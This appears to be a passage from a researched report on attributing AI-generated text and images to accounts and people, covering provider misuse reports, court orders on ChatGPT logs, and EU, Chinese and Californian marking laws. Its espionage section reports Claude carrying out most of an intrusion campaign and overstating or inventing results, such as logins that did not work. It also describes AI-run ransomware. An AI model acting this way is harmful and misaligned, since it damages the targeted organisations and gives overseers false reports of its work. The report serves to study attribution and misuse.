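In a later case, the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that the FBI already knew whose account it wanted. The log supplied the content of the conversations, but the suspect had been identified by other means.

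Pfefferkorn is more concerned about a warrant for everyone who entered a given prompt. If OpenAI could find one account from its prompt and responses, it could presumably produce a list of accounts too. Its policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts at issue, which should exclude such lists. But Google's experience suggests that these warrants could become common if OpenAI complied with them. After Google began complying with warrants for everyone whose phone had been near a certain place, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

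The hermit crab prompt would be a poor basis for such a warrant. Because the prompt is on a public page, the list would include every customer who had tried it, and almost all of them would have nothing to do with the hotel.

OpenAI discloses user content to law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. A private business can't apply for a warrant, so the hotel would first have to persuade the police to investigate a false caption.

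### Accounts that Anthropic found itself

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an investigation that began when the company detected suspicious use of Claude in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The operators had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

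At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far faster than a person could type. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The time of a single request is therefore weak evidence of who was at a keyboard.

The outputs were also an unreliable record of events. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. A log containing a model's claim to have broken into a system is therefore only weak evidence of a break-in, though it is strong evidence that the model wrote the claim.

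Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The report names no individuals and doesn't give the evidence linking the accounts to the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check that link. Anthropic also notes that it can see only how Claude is used.

The account behind a misuse case can belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole a company's API key, the code that lets a program use an account, and used it for about three weeks. Anyone who identified the culprit by the account alone would have blamed the company.

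According to the same report, Anthropic also found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers saw Claude's answers and thought Kimi had written them. If asked where such a text came from, they would have named the wrong model in good faith, and the text would have appeared in Anthropic's log under an account they had never heard of. If a company did this now, the text could also carry Claude's watermark, and a positive test would seem to contradict a customer who was telling the truth.

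### Seven tweets from one prompt

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI had both the log and the public copies. The company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The evidence for the link included posts on Rybar's accounts that matched ChatGPT outputs, and a request to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients.

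A user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. None of these accounts declared any connection to Rybar.

Somebody with access to the batch must have supplied the tweets to the six accounts. Six exact matches can't be chance, and the accounts probably didn't copy one another, because each posted a different tweet from the batch. But OpenAI could not confirm how the texts had reached the accounts, some of which also posted material that its models had not written. One person may have run all six, or the ChatGPT user may have sent the tweets to six other people.

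Another case in the report shows why a search needs to tolerate small changes. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, produced articles that appeared on African news sites under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist. Someone had removed the long dashes from one article on a Ghanaian site, probably to hide its origin, which left the text garbled. A search for the exact wording would have missed the article, though it still obviously resembled the original output. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from Meta. Facebook publicly listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for some of the pages that carried the content.

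Prompts can contain evidence of a post's origin that the post itself hides. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes users who wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English comments and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The posts promoted an institute that claimed to be in Israel. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it could not determine how the operators were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

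OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. An X account connected with one cluster had posted images that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI judged the shared images "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations", though they added to the impression that the operations were related.

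### Malware that left no log

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b locally. No prompts or responses passed through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had no log to search.

ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET took them for the work of malicious actors. In its own, more cautious announcement, ESET said it had not seen the program in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

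The doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built the program at NYU as a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews reports that they uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking its academic origin. They then contacted ESET, which updated its announcement on 3 September to say that their prototype closely resembled the samples.

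The model's output could not have identified PromptLock's makers. Each run produced different code from the same prompts, and anyone with a copy could have run the model. Investigators learned who had made PromptLock because its makers came forward with a prototype to compare, which criminals would have had no reason to do. VirusTotal's record of who uploaded the files might have been a useful lead, but it would have come from the upload rather than the model.

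Evidence about locally run models sometimes reaches a hosted service by accident. In another case from OpenAI's February report, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned about the local models only because the user brought it other reports to edit, which described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI found related activity online, but the content did not appear to come from its models.

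### What identified people

The table covers the five main cases.

| Case | What led to the actor | How far the identification went |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT warrant, 2025 | The suspect's own account of his prompts, followed by a search of OpenAI's records | An arrest, though the log's part in it is not public |
| Anthropic's intrusion case, 2025 | Records of how accounts used Claude | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state, with no individual named |
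| PromptLock, 2025 | The makers came forward, and their prototype resembled the samples | Named researchers |
| Rybar, 2026 | Prompts, and exact matches with public posts | A known network, but not who ran the six X accounts |
| Israeli-branded institute, 2026 | Language of the prompts, VPN use and matching posts | Probably Russia, with no operator named |

Account records were the starting point or an important step in every case except PromptLock, but they usually led to a cluster of accounts, a group or a country. Two cases were traced to particular people, partly because a suspect talked to an undercover agent in one and the New York researchers talked to ESET in the other.

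Payment data seems to have played a smaller part than one might expect. The warrant covered it, but the outcome is unknown. Anthropic reports that proxy services, which resell access to its models, often open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, so a payment record can identify a victim of the fraud rather than the account's user. Anthropic now requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that don't.

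Evidence about servers can be better. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report exposed his server's address and several access codes, which helped connect his activities, but the report identifies him only by his aliases. None of the published accounts of the five cases mentions a seized computer or phone. This may be because companies can't seize devices, and court records often become public much later.

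Watermarks did not identify a person or a model in any of the five cases. This is not a fair test of text watermarks, because all five cases began before the companies had put them into general use. The sample is also biased, since companies publish what their own records helped them find. But a watermark without an account code would have added little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already knew from their logs that their models had written the text and only lacked the customer's identity.

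### Twenty million conversations

To find those few accounts, a provider has to keep records of everyone's conversations. Letting outsiders search those records would create a further risk, which Krishna and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed the idea. Even a checker that answers only yes or no reveals whether a given text is in the log. Someone who suspected that a colleague had asked a chatbot to draft a resignation letter, for example, could submit likely versions until one matched.

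A copyright lawsuit has tested how far a court can make a provider keep its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI called the order an overreach that put its users' privacy at risk. According to *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025), a district judge upheld the order on 26 June, and it covered chats that users had marked for deletion.

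The duty ended on 26 September 2025, after about four months in which OpenAI might still have kept conversations that users deleted. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes that Wang made some exceptions, including logs that OpenAI had already saved under the order. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it no longer had to keep new conversations indefinitely, or any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The newspaper still wanted it to keep a set of data from April to September 2025.

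By then the dispute had moved on to disclosure. The newspaper asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded customers of the business and education versions and of the API. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over, and in December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found the company had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, since it would remove identifying details and a protective order covered the material. A district judge affirmed her rulings in January 2026, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

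Removing names works in this lawsuit because the newspaper wants to know what ChatGPT wrote, regardless of who received it. But the hotel already has the text or picture and needs the name, so removing identifying details would remove the evidence it wants. A request for one matching entry would expose far fewer people than a sample of 20 million conversations, but the provider could answer it only if it had kept everyone's entries in searchable form.

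The case may also reveal how well OpenAI can search its logs. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish the company, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content in training data and ChatGPT's outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If they are right, OpenAI already had the kind of search that Pfefferkorn inferred from the warrant. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in the main copyright dispute, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

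## What laws require to be marked and recorded

A court can order a company to hand over only the records it has kept, so it matters what the law makes companies mark and record. The European Union, China and California have all passed rules on marking AI output. None of these rules requires a provider to put a customer's name in the mark, and only China's require providers to record who received certain outputs.

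### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make sure people can detect that AI was involved. A provider is a company, public body or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The mark must show that AI was involved, but the article doesn't require it to identify a model or an account.

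The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, a few days after the EU published a late amendment, Regulation 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the amendment. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A picture that an older system made in October may therefore lawfully carry no mark.

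Marks will also appear on work that people did mostly by themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a mixture of human and AI material as synthetic content, unless the AI only helps with standard editing or leaves the input and its meaning substantially unchanged. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

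### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a technique. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for two layers of marking on most images, sound, video and text documents. The first is digitally signed and timestamped metadata that states whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The code only encourages signatories to name the company and system, and leaves the model version optional, but the signer's certificate would usually identify a company anyway. IPTC (2026), a standards body for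 the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description, although the code doesn't mention it.

Signatories must keep their signing keys secret, except where the setting makes this impossible, "for example in a local deployment scenario". The exception is sensible because a program can't easily hide a key from the owner of the computer it runs on, but it makes a signature from such a program weaker evidence.

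The code encourages signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If a user asks for personal details to be included, they should preferably go in a separate part of the record. In comments on the previous draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, warned that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and that companies would reach different answers. The final measure still doesn't settle the question. For example, a stranger can't identify Ruth from a serial number on her picture, but a company that keeps a list matching numbers to accounts can.

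The second layer is an invisible watermark. Raw text, such as a chat reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, though the experts expect this threshold to fall as methods improve. Many angry posts about a hotel would be short enough to be exempt. The evidence is still thin just above the threshold, since OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of unedited 200-token passages. For this reason, the code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts.

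### Logging became optional

The first draft of the code required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The final version makes both optional. It also says nothing in the measure creates "a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts".

A company that chooses to log for this purpose must log only output data. It must give users control over what it records and how long it keeps the record, and delete the outputs once they have served their purpose. Such a log could confirm that a company's model wrote a text without showing which customer asked for it. If Dan had been the customer, he would also have had some control over how long the evidence was kept. The clause seems to cover only logs for recognising output, so it probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's 30-day abuse-monitoring logs.

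Mandatory logs would have helped the hotel, but they would also have recorded what millions of people asked for in private, and the *New York Times* case shows that a court can later order a company to hand over such records. When logs are optional, whether an output can be traced to an account depends on the provider's policy.

### Detection results that a court could use

The code's rules on detection are more useful to investigators. Signatories must let anyone who submits a file to their detector download a signed result that includes a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. The hotel could then prove which file it tested, when, and what the detector reported. It would have to save its own copy of the result, since the company must delete the submitted file after the test.

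A signed result doesn't show how often the detector is wrong. The code requires signatories to measure their error rates on varied content but sets no maximum rate. WITNESS had said the draft needed strengthening in four areas, including public reporting.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a public "signpost", a second mark in the content that identifies which company's detector to use. Another is a service that sends a file to the relevant detectors. The signpost would be better for someone who doesn't know which company's AI might have made the content, because each extra detector they run adds its own false positives.

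When a company replaces a detector, the new one must still detect old marks. A company that closes must leave its detector with the authorities. Without these rules, a mark from 2026 might be unreadable by the time a case reaches trial.

### Open weights and private users in Europe

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 50. A company that offers a complete open-source image generator in the EU therefore has to mark its output. The duty falls on providers of systems, so it does not cover a developer that publishes only a model. The code invites model developers to sign and encourages them to build in watermarks. Freshfields notes that the final text softened the requirements for model-level marking.

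Signatories must normally forbid users to remove metadata marks. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, they need only "alert users to this best practice" in the documentation. FLUX.2's licence forbids some uses, so the model may not qualify for this lighter rule. WITNESS wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models, but these would have been hard to meet for text because ordinary fine-tuning removes most of the marks that researchers have put into weights.

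Ruth and Dan probably have no duty under Article 50, because the Act's definition of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, excludes personal, non-professional use. If Dan had made the picture for a rival hotel as part of his job, the hotel would be the deployer and would have to disclose that the scene was artificial. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). The authorities could fine the hotel only if they found out that Dan had made the picture for it.

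### China's labels and logs

China's rules go furthest in requiring labels that identify the provider. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require providers to put visible labels on many kinds of AI content and a hidden label in the metadata of files. The hidden label must include a statement that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a number for the item. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

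A provider may supply content without the visible label at a customer's request if the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months, about six times as long as OpenAI's default. Earlier rules on synthetic media, in effect since January 2023, also require services to check users' real identities, for example by phone number, before letting them publish.

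If Dan had obtained an unlabelled crab from such a service, the police might be able to trace the number in the file to a log entry, then to an account and a phone number. But reposting may strip the metadata, the log may have expired, or the phone number may belong to somebody else.

Online platforms have to check files for the hidden label. They label content for users as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform merely detects signs of it. This is better than a single "AI" badge because readers can see what kind of evidence supports the label.

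Someone who runs a model privately is not a service provider under these rules. People who post AI content online must still declare it, and the Measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels.

### California's hidden disclosures

The California AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose publicly available AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and sound, but not text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU duty began.

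Each item must carry a hidden disclosure that gives, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must also be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must offer a free public detector that does not reveal data that could be associated with a particular user.

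The unique identifier might still help tell two customers apart. If Ruth and Dan had generated the same crab on the same service and received different identifiers, an investigator could tell which copy had spread. Linking the identifier to an account would need a log, which the Act doesn't require.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download must also not knowingly offer, under California law, any system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. This could significantly affect Hugging Face. The rule does not stop people from changing the software after they download it.

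| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What providers mark | Images, sound, video and text; under the code, text only from 200 tokens | Visible labels on many kinds of content, and hidden labels in files | Images, video and sound from large services |
| Does the mark identify the user? | No | No, but it includes a number for the item | No, but it includes a unique identifier |
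| What providers must log | Nothing under Article 50 or the code | Recipients of content without visible labels, for at least six months | Nothing under this Act |
| Someone running a model privately | Probably no duty for personal use | Must declare AI content when posting it | No marking duty; rules for download sites from 2027 |

### How courts authenticate machine evidence

These laws require marks but do not specify what a mark proves in court. DLA Piper expects provenance records and detection results to become relevant in disputes over authenticity or attribution, but courts will weigh them under the ordinary rules of evidence.

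Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must first produce enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is, for example by describing a process and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify a computer record in writing, so OpenAI could certify a log entry without sending a witness. The committee that drafted the rule noted that such a certificate establishes only that the output came from the computer, so the hotel would still have to prove who was using the account.

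The rule against hearsay covers statements by people, so it usually does not apply to machine output. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker on a satellite image was not hearsay because Google Earth had placed it there, but that a party could still challenge its accuracy. The same reasoning would probably apply to a watermark detector's report.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party relying on a text watermark would then need to show the court how often the detector is wrong, and Anthropic, for example, has published no such figure. Critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts,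 whom the other side can cross-examine. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

The same committee drafted a separate rule on deepfakes but held it in reserve. It would require someone challenging an item to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. If Dan offered the crab picture in court as a photograph, the hotel could rerun the published FLUX.2 example, and Dan would almost certainly lose the argument.

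No well-known ruling has yet depended on a SynthID result or a Content Credential. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge concluded that video testimony was a deepfake and dismissed the case. She relied mainly on what she could see, such as a face that barely moved, and on inconsistent file data. The Chinese guiding case on watermarks and copyright ownership suggests some caution about marks in general.

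Under the EU's regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, courts presume that a "qualified" electronic seal correctly shows where data came from and that a qualified timestamp shows the right time. Only providers that national authorities have approved can issue these seals and timestamps, and C2PA's trust list is a separate system. A company could use a qualified seal on its pictures. Courts would then presume that the company was the source, but the seal would not name the customer.

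### What customers agree to

OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 state that "Output may not be unique and other users may receive similar output". They assign OpenAI's rights in an output to the customer who received it, but that assignment doesn't cover what other customers receive. Developers who use Gemini accept under Google's terms that Google may generate the same or similar content for others.

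Such a clause helps a customer accused of copying, because the provider has acknowledged that separate requests can produce matching results. But the clause doesn't specify how often this happens, and it binds only the provider and its customers, so the hotel could still argue that a particular match was too unlikely to be a coincidence.

American copyright law already has a test for that argument. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), a songwriter claimed that the Bee Gees copied his tune in "How Deep Is Your Love". He had little evidence that they had ever heard it, so he relied on the similarity of the songs. The appeals court ruled against him, holding that similarity alone can prove copying only if it rules out coincidence, independent creation and a common source. A prompt and seed on a public web page are a common source, so Ruth could not prove that Dan copied her crab just by showing that the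 pictures were identical.
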